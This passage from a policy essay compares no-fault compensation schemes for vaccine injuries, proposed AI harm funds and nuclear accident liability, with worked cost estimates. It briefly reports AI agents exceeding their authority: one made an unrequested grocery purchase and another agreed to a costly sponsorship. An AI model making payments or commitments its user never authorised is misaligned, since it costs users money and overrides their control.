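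The case that legal protection weakened care is stronger for the people who give the injections than for manufacturers. Shoulder injuries often happen because the needle goes in too high. A pharmacy could prevent many of them with a little training, but it has the same protection as the manufacturer and pays nothing into the fund. The health department tried to remove these injuries from the table in January 2021 and then reversed the decision. Nobody has shown that vaccinators became more careless, and petitions could also have risen because more people heard about the programme. Still, the fund spends a good deal of money on avoidable injuries, and the tax that finances it falls on manufacturers.

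The liability shield has probably done little harm to vaccine design, mainly because regulators and the threat of losing sales replaced much of the pressure from lawsuits. But the evidence consists of a handful of histories and one broad estimate, and no study has compared similar vaccines with and without the shield.

### The fight over the table in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary, accused the programme of corruption and promised to overhaul it. In January 2026 his department dismissed half the members of the advisory commission that reviews changes to the table, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026). In March a group aligned with Kennedy petitioned him to add more than 300 injuries to the table and threatened to sue if he refused, according to Insurance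 Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026).

In October, the table still listed 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. To change it, Kennedy has to consult the commission, hold a public comment period and be ready to defend the result in court.

A presumption of causation is affordable only if the illness is rare or the evidence ties it closely to the vaccine. Kennedy has argued that the programme should cover autism. About one American eight-year-old in 31 has an autism diagnosis, or roughly 116,000 children from each year's births. If the table presumed that vaccines had caused all those cases, and each child received the average 2025 award of $138,000, the programme would pay $16 billion a year and the fund would run out in under four months. Real awards would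 be much larger, because some of these children need lifelong care.

Kennedy's changes to the vaccine schedule have also caused a dispute over which vaccines the programme covers. It covers those that the government recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. In January the government stopped recommending that all children get several of these vaccines, but a court blocked key parts of its changes in March. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has worked with Kennedy, argues that when a vaccine is no longer recommended as routine, the programme stops covering it and its maker loses liability protection. Other lawyers doubt this, according to Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program*, and one points out that the department would first have to amend the table formally.

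There are also plans to help people with COVID-19 claims. In July the department said it would draft an injury table for COVID-19 countermeasures (Fierce Pharma, *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*). The *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (Office of Rep. Doggett, 2026) would instead move the vaccines into the main programme.

### Why the scheme works for vaccines

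The main American programme is slow and its compensation caps are out of date, but it has paid more than 13,000 people, and manufacturers have kept making vaccines. The programme depends on several conditions that many other products don't meet.

The programme covers only 16 types of vaccine, up from six when it began, so experts can study each one separately and spend years debating a single entry in the table if they need to. Manufacturers also know how many doses they sell, so the government can tax each dose and estimate how often injuries happen.

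Medical evidence on causation is probably the most important condition. Millions of people receive nearly the same vaccine on a known date, so researchers can compare them with people who didn't receive it. They have found that a flu vaccine may cause one or two extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million doses. That rate is little help in deciding whether the vaccine caused the teacher's illness. In any million people, another one or two would develop the syndrome by chance during the 40 days that the table allows. Perhaps half of those who qualify would therefore have become ill without the vaccine, and the program pays everyone who qualifies because nobody can tell which half. The 1,000 patients who deteriorated after following a translated sheet present the same difficulty, but here the overpayment is small enough for a 75-cent tax to cover.

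Spreading the cost so widely also has to be justified. Vaccinating a child protects classmates and grandparents, and American states require several vaccines for school, so the German court's idea of sacrifice fits vaccine injuries well. The idea is much less suited to cases where a person uses a product for private convenience or a company uses it to save on wages.

The COVID-19 claims suggest that these conditions are necessary but not enough. There were only a few vaccines, the government counted the doses, and the public benefit was enormous. The emergency scheme still paid almost nobody, because Congress had set a short deadline and a high standard of proof and had not provided an independent judge.

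Finally, a regulator has to approve each product before sale and be able to stop its use afterwards. Without lawsuits over design, the manufacturer's main financial reason to prevent rare injuries is the fear of losing approval or customers. This safeguard worked for RotaShield, but only because officials were collecting injury reports and were willing to act on fifteen of them.

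## A no-fault compensation fund for AI harms

AI meets few of the conditions that make the vaccine programme workable. Language models aren't supplied in countable doses, regulators don't usually approve each version before release, and doctors have no body of studies linking particular outputs to particular injuries. Several researchers have proposed compensation funds for AI anyway. Without one, people who are injured even though everyone took care mostly depend on a company choosing to pay. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, found that AI companies were the main providers of compensation, in 53 cases. Some paid after legal proceedings and others paid voluntarily.

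### Five proposals

The most detailed plan, from Pearl's 2019 law review article *Compensation at the Crossroads*, covers only driverless cars. Pearl proposed a fund for people injured or killed by cars that need no human to watch the road. The American road safety agency would run it, and buyers and sellers would split a tax on each car. Victims could sue only after applying to the fund and seeing its offer. Pearl left out cars that rely on an alert driver, because the driver's inattention is the more likely cause of those crashes.

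*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes a fund for AI in general that draws on deposit insurance, which repays savers when a bank fails. AI firms in each sector would pay in advance, according to their risk. The fund would compensate people who can't win a lawsuit because nobody could have foreseen the system's behavior or the resulting harm, and people whose cases would be too expensive or complicated for a court.

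A framework for a compensation fund, published in 2024 in the *International Review of Law, Computers and Technology*, builds on the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Providers of those systems would pay for the physical and psychiatric injuries the systems cause, and victims wouldn't have to show a defect.

In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Tran focused on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Under Tran's proposal, the state would compensate people injured by these tests. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), Haykel's report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared lawsuits, legal immunity and no-fault funds as ways to deal with harm from AI agents.

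| Proposal | Who pays | Who may claim | What they must show | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Buyers and sellers of driverless cars | People injured in crashes, or their estates | An injury from such a car | Ends against the car's makers if the victim accepts the award |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI firms, sector by sector | People whose lawsuits would fail or cost too much | Harm from AI that was unforeseeable or too hard to litigate | Ends if the victim accepts the award |
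| 2024 EU framework | Providers, or distributors of foreign systems | Injured people and some relatives | An injury from a high-risk system | Continues for property and financial losses; the fund might sue too |
| Tran | The state | People harmed by sandbox tests | Harm and its link to the AI system | Undecided; the scheme would work alongside strict liability |
| Haykel | Undecided, with industry-funded schemes as models | Victims of AI agents, perhaps starting with financial losses | Harm of a listed type | Might continue for severe injuries |

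The hospital patient whose discharge sheet lost the word "not" would struggle to get compensation from several of these funds. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's main category excludes her because the hospital knew the error rate. Her case isn't complicated either, since she loses in court simply because everyone took care. Under the 2024 framework, her claim would depend on whether the translation model counts as high-risk, and the boiler company's customer-service agent probably wouldn't count. The EU's main rules for high-risk systems were also still to come in August 2026, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The care-home resident who ate the wrong vegetable, by contrast, is the kind of person Erdélyi and Erdélyi wanted to help.

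Limiting a fund to unforeseeable harm also gives both the victim and the firm an incentive to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. In court, the victim would argue that the firm should have foreseen it, but here the fund's staff would have to find any carelessness themselves. It would be simpler to pay for every covered injury that AI causes and investigate carelessness afterwards.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also make negligence harder to prove. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. They would add the social usefulness of AI, *U*, so that the firm is careless only if *P* × *L* is greater than *B* + *U*. A developer that skipped a $1 million precaution against $3 million of expected injuries would be careless under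 Hand's formula, but not under theirs if a court valued the model's usefulness at $5 million. Adding *U* makes sense only if the precaution would destroy that usefulness. Otherwise it excuses a developer for leaving out a cheap improvement to a valuable model, and the fund pays for the harm.

### Which harms a fund could list

Unlike the vaccine table, an AI table would probably have to list types of error instead of products, because a developer may replace a model before officials decide whether to list it.

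| Harm | Evidence available | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a payment its user didn't authorise | The instructions and the payment, in the agent's log | Users who regret a purchase |
| A car crashes while driving itself | The car's own records | Crashes that another driver caused |
| A patient follows a wrong medical instruction | The instruction and the medical records | Patients who would have got worse anyway |
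| Someone loses a grant, a job or a loan | The faulty form or score | Whether the application would have succeeded |
| A model makes false statements about someone | The statements, if anyone kept them | Who read them and what they did as a result |
| Someone's mental health declines over months of use | Conversations and a diagnosis | No clear starting date and many other possible causes |

Haykel suggests a pilot scheme for the first row, covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum size. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 on eggs for a *Washington Post* reporter who had logged it into his grocery account but never told it to buy anything. The pilot would presumably exclude a loss that small, but it might help the man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos costing 24,000 Swiss francs. American law already limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic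 transfers, often to $50 if they report them quickly, but the limit generally doesn't apply when they gave the person who made the transfer access to their account. How that exception applies to a software agent is unsettled, so a fund could cover losses that existing law may not.

A fund doesn't have to determine which design choice led to an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is often hard to do, partly because developers don't publish full information about how they manage risk. But the fund still has to connect the error to the injury. Haykel writes that a no-fault scheme need only verify that harm occurred and belongs to a covered category, which leaves out this connection, the hardest part of many claims.

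The vaccine programme deals with this by presuming causation. The cost of doing the same for AI depends on the share of qualifying people whom AI injured. If that share is *p*, the fund pays 1/*p* dollars for every dollar of harm AI caused. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu vaccination, *p* may be about half, so the programme pays about $2 for each dollar of vaccine injury. Of the patients who got worse after following a translated sheet, one in ten did so because of the model, so the fund would pay $10 for each dollar of harm the model caused, which leads to the 20 cents a task calculated earlier.

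A narrower table entry would reduce overpayment. It might cover only patients whose sheet omitted a warning about a painkiller, who then took that painkiller, and whose liver failed within ten days. If the sheet caused the injury in nine out of ten of those cases, the fund would pay about $1.11 for each dollar of harm the sheet caused. But people injured by unusual errors would fall outside the table and have to prove causation themselves.

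Eligibility can't be defined so narrowly for slow psychological harm. Suppose 100 million people use chatbots, 5 million of them would develop depression this year anyway, and the chatbots cause another 50,000 cases. If the fund presumed that chatbots caused all 5.05 million cases, it would pay about $101 for every dollar of harm they did. The 2024 framework includes recognised psychiatric injuries and suggests a list of conditions like the one used by the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks. But the September 11 list works because the claimants were near known places at known times.

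Lost opportunities are easier to value. If two in five correct applications for the florist's £60,000 grant succeed, the mistake on her form cost her an expected £24,000, which a fund could pay her. Grant-makers often publish their success rates, but hardly anyone knows the odds for a particular job applicant. Harm to reputation is even harder to value because, unlike a newspaper that prints the same sentence for all its readers, a chatbot may repeat a false accusation to ten people or ten thousand, and only the developer could count them.

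### What to charge for

AI has no unit that a fund could charge by as easily as existing and proposed funds charge for other products. The government can tax vaccines by the dose and the cars in Pearl's proposal by the vehicle. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea pay into an international pollution fund by the tonne. But one AI "task" may be a two-word translation and another a whole night of an agent's work. If the fund charged by the amount of computing, a long poem would cost more than a short but dangerous medical instruction.

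Erdélyi and Erdélyi's sector funds would make this easier, because each could choose its own unit, such as a discharge sheet or a payment. But smaller funds have less money to draw on in a bad year. A fund also needs a rule for free models. Kahn (2026) warned in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A fund could cover injuries from open models without charging the people who release them, but paying customers of other models would then bear the cost.

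Setting the tax rate is difficult even when the unit being taxed is as easy to count as a car. Pearl took the roughly 35,000 fatal crashes and 2.4 million injuries a year on American roads, assumed that driverless cars would prevent 94% of them, and estimated that the fund would pay about $2 billion a year. With sales of 7.4 million cars a year, that would mean a tax of $270 per car. But the remaining 6% of fatal crashes would be 2,100, and Pearl's calculation uses 1,050. It also uses half the correct number of injuries. Correcting both figures raises the total to nearly $4 billion a year and the tax to about $530 per car.

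Two other assumptions partly offset each other. Pearl priced every injury at $7,000, an average for mild and moderate injuries, which makes the tax too low. The estimate also assumes that every car on the road is driverless but that only about half of new cars pay the tax, which makes it too high. A tax of several hundred dollars would still be a small part of the price of a car. But Pearl had decades of crash statistics. Haykel calls the lack of comparable data on AI agents a "critical bottleneck" and proposes a federal programme for reporting AI incidents to address it.

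### Paying for the shared fault

In the worked example, a levy of 2 cents on each of the year's billion tasks raises $20 million, enough to compensate the 100 people injured by isolated errors. That doesn't include the cost of running the fund. If legal fees came to 45 cents per dollar of awards, as they did in the vaccine programme in 2025, the levy would have to rise to 2.9 cents.

The shared fault also costs an expected 2 cents a task, so a levy of 4 cents covers both kinds of harm on average, before running costs. But the extra 2 cents would take a century to build up $2 billion. If the fund earned 3% a year above inflation, it would need about 47 years, and there is a 38% chance the fault would happen before then. If it happened at the end of year ten, the fund would have little more than a tenth of the $2 billion.

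Erdélyi and Erdélyi wanted firms to pay in advance. They doubted that the fund would ever need to collect more after an accident, because they considered shocks large enough to empty it a remote possibility. But a shock with a 1% chance of happening each year has an almost 10% chance of happening within a decade, so the fund also needs money from someone other than the firms.

The fund could borrow $1.8 billion at 5% over 30 years, which would cost about $117 million a year, or 12 cents a task on top of the levy for isolated errors. But customers might be abandoning the faulty model just as the fund began to charge them more. If the number of tasks halved, the repayments would rise to 23 cents a task and drive away still more customers. Lenders would foresee this and probably insist on a compulsory levy across the whole AI industry.

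Reinsurance spares the fund that sudden increase but costs money every year, at most 12 cents a task by the earlier estimate. Tran's 2026 paper on cross-border harm mentions another source, the catastrophe bond. Investors buy the bond, earn interest and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The fund and the investors have to agree in advance on exactly what counts as the disaster, which is easier for an earthquake of a certain strength than for a faulty update.

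A state guarantee would probably be cheapest, since governments can usually borrow at lower rates than companies and don't have to hold $2 billion in reserve. If the government charged the fund 2 cents a task for the guarantee, taxpayers would break even on average. But nobody knows the true probability of a shared fault, and a government keen to attract AI companies could easily persuade itself that it was very low.

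### Rewarding safer models

A flat levy discourages tasks that are hardly worth doing, but it does much less to encourage safety. Two developers might each perform half of the billion tasks, one with a model that causes 1 cent of harm per task through isolated errors and the other with a model that causes 3 cents. At 2 cents per task, each would pay $10 million a year, even though the safer developer's model causes $5 million of harm and its rival's causes $15 million.

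Voluntary membership would lead to adverse selection, as Haykel warns, because the safer developer would leave. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would therefore make membership compulsory. That would keep the safer developer in the fund, where it would still subsidise its rival.

The usual answer is to adjust each developer's levy to its record. This would work well for the two large developers, because one would injure about 25 people a year and the other about 75, too large a gap to be luck. But a start-up that performed 5 million tasks with an average model would injure someone only about once every two years, so the fund could learn very little from a clean record.

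A developer's record also can't show the risk of a shared fault, because such a fault may never have happened. To judge that risk, the fund would have to look at what developers do. Releasing updates in stages cost the developer in the earlier example $8 million a year and prevented $20 million of expected harm. A discount of more than $8 million would make the precaution worthwhile for the developer, and the fund could offer up to $20 million and still break even.

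A levy that depends on incidents also gives firms a reason to hide them. Victims would file most reports, which helps, but the firms hold the logs. The fund could presume causation whenever a firm refused to hand over its logs or hadn't kept any.

Pearl instead relied on membership in the fund as the incentive. Manufacturers could join only if they shared safety data and took part in a programme to improve their designs. The agency could, for example, require every member to install a security update and expel any manufacturer that refused. But an expelled manufacturer's future victims would also lose access to the fund, so the agency might hesitate to use its strongest penalty.

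The fund could also pay the victim first and then recover the money from any firm that had been careless. America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund works this way, and both Haykel and the 2024 framework consider this approach for AI. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that lawsuits to recover the money bring back much of the delay and expense that a fund is meant to avoid. That matters less if the victim has already been paid. The fund would be a much stronger opponent than the neighbour above the blocked flue, since it would see hundreds of cases and could demand logs from every member. It wouldn't have to sue often, as long as firms knew it would pursue obvious carelessness.

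### Public money and private profit

Tran's sandbox scheme would use public money, which Tran calls a form of innovation subsidy. It would let small firms, especially in poorer countries, test AI without risking bankruptcy. Tran cites the vaccine programme as a precedent, but a scheme that relies on the public budget is closer to the American programme for emergency countermeasures.

The better argument is that the state helps create the risk. If a regulator suspends a safety rule for a test, an injured person can no longer cite a breach of that rule as evidence of carelessness. The firm may still be legally liable, but the victim's claim is much weaker. Regulatory sandboxes differ in how they treat liability. Participants in the EU's sandboxes avoid administrative fines if they follow the regulator's guidance, but they remain fully liable for damage to outsiders. Under Utah's law, the state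 isn't liable for losses arising from its programme.

Paying for injuries is a poor way to subsidise start-ups, though, because the most dangerous firms receive the most money. If one test causes $10,000 of expected harm and another causes $500,000, the state gives the second firm 50 times as much help. Giving each firm an equal grant and charging a levy based on risk would support small companies without rewarding the more dangerous test. Tran also acknowledges that liability rules haven't yet been shown to hold back AI innovation, so the need for a subsidy is uncertain.

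The objection is stronger outside sandboxes. In the 2026 paper, Tran warns that public schemes could leave companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses, and might encourage countries to compete by weakening their rules. The case for public support is also weaker for AI than for vaccination. When a hospital saves nearly $20 on a translated sheet, most of the benefit goes to the hospital and its patients, who can afford the 4 cents.

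### Ten thousand claims at once

The fund in the worked example would receive about 100 valid claims in an ordinary year, but 10,000 after a shared fault. An office able to decide 500 claims a year would need 20 years to decide them all. Under the COVID-19 scheme, a small office has already handled a rush of claims badly.

A shared fault makes proof easier because investigators would have to establish only once that the update removed warnings from discharge sheets. Staff could then check whether each claimant received a faulty sheet and suffered a matching injury, and pay a fixed amount for each type of injury. The 2024 framework would let one official decide simple claims and give complicated ones to a panel of three.

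A fund can also limit who may claim, but not every limit suits residual harm. In 12 American states, no-fault car insurance pays for ordinary injuries, and Haykel notes that such systems let people with severe injuries sue. An AI fund with the same limit would leave the hospital patient with a lawsuit she can't win. Erdélyi and Erdélyi report a widespread view that guarantee schemes should pay only for substantial losses, and that limit makes more sense for residual harm. People can usually absorb small losses themselves, so the fund could save its money for losses they can't absorb.

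### Harm across borders

In Tran's example of the medical chatbot, the developer is American, and the deploying firm and the patients are in Southeast Asia. An American fund might not cover those patients, and a local fund might struggle to collect from the developer. The oil pollution fund avoids a similar problem by charging whoever receives the oil, wherever the tanker loaded it. A country could charge for every AI service sold to its residents, just as many already collect sales taxes from foreign streaming companies. The 2024 framework would bill the distributor when the provider is outside the EU. If the local firm had downloaded an open model, there would be no foreign sale to charge, so the firm would have to pay the levy itself.

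A small country's fund could also run short in some years. If its residents used AI for 10 million tasks a year, a 2-cent levy on each task would raise $200,000, enough to compensate one injury. There would be one injury a year on average, but two or more in about a quarter of years. Countries with small markets would therefore need to share a fund or buy reinsurance.

Some victims would also live outside the country that collected the levy. For example, a German company's AI agent might delete a Kenyan clinic's appointment records, causing patients to miss treatment. European motor insurers have handled a similar problem since the 1950s through the green card system. An office in the country of the crash pays the victim, then reclaims the money from the foreign driver's insurer or the corresponding office in the driver's home country. National AI funds could do the same, provided both countries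 had funds and agreed on what they covered.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, COVAX, which supplied vaccines to poorer countries, set up a larger international scheme that provided no-fault compensation in 92 of them. Tran's sandbox paper reports that no-fault cover grew from 28 national programmes in December 2019 to more than 130 countries two years later, and the COVAX scheme accounts for most of that growth. The scheme reached war zones and places without working courts, and it tied payments to average income in the claimant's country. An AI fund that set payments this way would cost less, but a developer would then pay less for injuring someone in a poor country than someone in a rich one.

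Tran doubts that governments will agree on a similar scheme for AI soon. They would have to define an AI incident, some have few people who could investigate one, and the United States and China each have reasons to avoid commitments that might slow their own companies. With the vaccine scheme, there was also something to bargain over, because manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits before they shipped the doses. AI developers already sell to many of the same countries without such a scheme, so they have less reason to help pay for one.

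## How nuclear accident liability works

American nuclear law collects most of the money for an accident after it happens, from every company that owns a large reactor. This avoids the risk that a fund built up in advance will have to pay out before it has saved enough. Congress created the scheme in 1957, when insurers faced much the same difficulty that the $2 billion shared fault would pose for them.

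### Why insurers would not cover reactors alone

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, insurers could expect only a handful of nuclear customers and had no accidents to learn from. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, said in a 2021 report to Congress that insurers had until then never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of liability cover. In 1956 they formed a pool, in which each company took a share of every policy, and offered $60 million.

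That was four times the previous record but far too little. In March 1957, government scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Power companies and their suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out of the business unless their liability was limited.

The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Operators bought $60 million of insurance, and the government provided a $500 million backstop, meaning a state promise to pay losses above what private insurance and industry pools cover. Nobody would owe anything beyond that. The limit was 8% of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate, so it protected the companies at least as much as the backstop protected people living near the plants.

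### The layers today

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. It required the owners of large reactors to pay retrospective premiums, which members of a pool owe only after an accident. The limit was then $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, these premiums could total $400 million. Together with $160 million of ordinary insurance, they matched the old total of $560 million, and the government's coverage of large reactors ended.

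The sums are now much larger. The table uses figures from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, $158 million for each | $15.0 billion |
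| 5% surcharge | The same owners, $7.9 million for each reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The first layer is the scheme's retention, the part of a loss that the liable party or its own insurer pays before a shared pool does. Covering this layer cost the average site about $1.5 million in 2025. The second layer costs owners very little until an accident happens, because nobody has to set aside the $15 billion in advance.

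The pool pays out slowly. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the pool yields about $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to pay in full. Congress set a yearly limit because a larger bill could bankrupt owners. The NRC found that smaller companies, and those with several reactors, might struggle if the yearly charge rose above $50 million per reactor. Even under the current limit, a company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion in total for an accident at another company's plant.

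The industry owes nothing above the cap. Congress has committed itself by law to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary, but the act doesn't specify an amount or a source of money, so this commitment is much weaker than the 1957 backstop. The government still provides a backstop for small reactors. The owner of a reactor that generates between 10 megawatts of heat and 100 megawatts of electricity buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government pays the rest up to $560 million.

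The neighbours can't easily fill the gap with first-party insurance, because American home and business policies exclude nuclear accidents. That kind of insurance works reasonably well for the insured neighbour above the blocked flue.

### From the accident to a payment

Consider a dairy farmer who lives eight miles from a reactor that overheats and releases radioactive material.

1. Officials tell her to leave. The insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, pays her hotel and food bills within days, without asking who was at fault. She would get this help even if officials evacuated the area as a precaution and nothing escaped.
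2. The NRC decides whether the accident is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which means a substantial release that has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage outside the plant. If it is, the defendants lose most of their legal defences. The farmer has to prove only her loss, its size and its cause.
3. The defendants or the NRC can move every lawsuit to one federal court in the district where the accident happened. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage and its cause.
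4. The site's insurers pay valid claims up to $500 million. If damages look likely to exceed that, the pool bills the owners of the other reactors as well as the one that failed.
5. If the court thinks claims may exceed the cap, it stops payments at 15% of the total, about $2.4 billion, until it has approved a plan for sharing out the rest. The plan has to reserve money for illnesses that nobody has discovered yet.
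6. The president sends Congress an estimate of the damage and a proposal for paying the remainder.

If the NRC decides at the second step that the accident wasn't extraordinary, state law governs much of the farmer's claim. Most states now impose strict liability for nuclear accidents, but federal courts have usually required claimants to show that the radiation exceeded federal dose limits.

Strict liability also does little for her if she develops cancer 20 years later. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in her district would have developed cancer anyway and the accident raised that to 41. The chance that the accident caused any particular case is one in 41, far below the level of proof most states require. Price-Anderson leaves proof of causation to the states, so she could be owed nothing for the illness even with billions of dollars left in the pool.

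### Channelling

Channelling is a rule that directs all liability for a nuclear accident to one party, whoever else contributed. A farmer harmed by the accident therefore doesn't need to find out whether a welder, a valve maker or the control-room staff caused it. Western European governments adopted the rule in the Paris Convention of 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 offered similar terms to the rest of the world.

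Under both treaties, the victim can claim only from the operator of the plant, who is liable even without fault and must carry insurance. Even if a faulty valve caused the meltdown, the valve maker owes the victim nothing. The operator can recover money from the valve maker only if their contract expressly says so. It can also recover money from an individual who meant to cause the damage. The courts of a single country, usually the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims.

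Channelling lets insurers offer the operator more coverage. If 100 firms helped to build and service a plant and each wanted its own $500 million policy, insurers would have to commit $50 billion to one possible accident. They would more likely offer each firm a small policy. With one policy per site, they can commit all their capacity to that policy.

American law achieves a similar result through insurance. The farmer may sue the valve maker, but the operator's policy also covers anyone else who is liable, except the federal government. The money comes from the same layers of coverage whoever loses in court, so she may as well claim from the operator. Lawyers call this economic channelling, and they call the treaties' approach legal channelling. After the accident at Three Mile Island, this arrangement protected the plant's owners and every firm that had supplied equipment, engineering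 or maintenance.

The drawback of both kinds is that a careless supplier avoids paying most of the damages. India tried to prevent this with a 2010 law that let its nuclear operator recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. American and French companies built no reactors there under that law, though they also disagreed with India about price. In December 2025, India's parliament passed a new law without the provision.

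Even investors who won't operate a reactor worry about liability. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times story reposted by nuclear-news, reports that in July 2026 a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama was being delayed by fears that Japanese lenders might have to pay for an American meltdown. American officials had told the Japanese that they would bear no liability but hadn't put it in legal terms. The operator's cover would presumably extend to a lender that a court found liable, but because this isn't certain, it offers banks little reassurance.

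### Four separate choices

People often describe nuclear liability as a single package. It combines four rules, and a legislature could adopt any of them without the others.

| | Strict | Exclusive to one party | Capped | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American reactors | After an extraordinary occurrence, and otherwise in most states | No, but one scheme pays for everybody | Yes | Yes |
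| Japanese reactors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reactors under the revised Paris Convention | Yes | Yes | If the country chooses, at no less than €700 million | Yes |
| American car drivers | Usually not | No | No | In nearly every state |
| Makers of defective products in the EU | Yes | No | No | No |

Strict liability means that the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Exclusive liability means that only one designated party can be sued, so the victim knows whom to claim against. A cap limits how much that party can lose, and compulsory insurance ensures that some money is available to pay claims.

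Some of these rules work badly without the others. If the law makes the operator exclusively liable but doesn't require insurance, a victim has nobody else to sue when the operator goes bankrupt. If the law caps liability without making it strict, she has to prove fault and may still recover only part of her loss. Strict liability without insurance leaves the judgment-proof problem, in which the operator doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it caused.

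Insurers told the NRC that the cap encourages them to commit as much money as they do. But insurers' liability can be capped without capping the operator's. When Germany still had working reactors, it required about $2.8 billion of financial cover, much of it from the operators' promises to support one another, and made the operator liable without limit above that.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area.

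The insurers opened a local office on 31 March and within two days had advanced money to 2,400 people, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, which supports the Price-Anderson Act. In all, they paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 evacuees and $92,000 for lost wages to 636 people. They asked families to return whatever they hadn't spent, and some did, sending back several thousand dollars.

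The lawsuits took much longer, and the last of them ended in 2003. In 1981 the insurers settled claims for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant for $20 million and paid another $5 million into a public health fund. The NRC had decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver of defences never applied, even though this was the largest nuclear accident in American history. About 2,000 people sued over their health, and a federal judge dismissed their claims in 1996 because they couldn't show they had received a harmful dose.

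The insurers paid roughly $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to lawyers and other expenses. That was about half of the $140 million available from private insurance at the time, so nobody had to pay a retrospective premium. No accident since then has come close to requiring one, and the second layer, which holds more than 90% of the scheme's money, has never been used.

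### Fukushima

In 2011, Japan's law made the operator of a nuclear plant strictly and exclusively liable for accidents, with no cap. It required 120 billion yen of cover for each site (about $1.5 billion at the time). When an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant that March, three reactors melted down and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

Private insurers paid nothing because their policies excluded earthquakes and tsunamis. The government paid the 120 billion yen under a separate agreement for such disasters. The plant's owner, TEPCO, owed the rest but was not expected to be able to pay it.

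In May 2011 TEPCO accepted state support on conditions that included paying compensation without an upper limit. The government set up a public body and gave it bonds to exchange for cash, initially up to 5 trillion yen, or about $60 billion. The body passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies then repay the body over decades, largely out of their customers' electricity bills, while the state pays the interest. The government has since raised the limit on the bonds to more than 15 trillion yen, and in 2012 it bought a controlling stake in TEPCO for 1 trillion yen.

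Damages to the public from the Fukushima accident have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The NRC puts the accident's total cost at more than $200 billion in 2011 prices, but that figure includes costs such as replacing the electricity from idle plants. In late 2023 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant would cost 23.4 trillion yen.

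Strict liability helped the Fukushima victims considerably because they never had to prove that TEPCO should have built a higher sea wall. TEPCO's shareholders had to prove a similar failure when they sued its former executives. The shareholders won in 2022 but lost on appeal in 2025, because the higher court thought the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami. Under negligence, evacuees could have spent fourteen years arguing over whether the tsunami was foreseeable.

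TEPCO had unlimited liability but owed more than it had, so after the accident the government had to improvise a retrospective pool that included companies that had never agreed to join one. The cap might be higher than usual for a similar American accident, because the Congressional Research Service counts each of three reactors as a separate incident for the second layer. That would make $47.8 billion available, about half of what Japan's victims have received.

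### Whether the cap is a subsidy

The liability cap saves operators the premium they would otherwise pay to insure losses above $16.3 billion, and the public carries that risk. The NRC says that the act has achieved its aims at negligible cost to the public, and the cap has cost taxpayers almost nothing so far. That is a weak argument, because the uninsured risk costs the public nothing until an accident exceeds the cap. In *Trump Sweetens the Nuclear Energy Pot, But Will Anyone Play?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Firey (2026) counts the act among the many breaks that government gives nuclear power.

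Estimates of how much the liability cap is worth to reactor operators vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor, using the prices that insurers charged for small losses to estimate the chance of large ones. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation in 1998, which reduced the figure to $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

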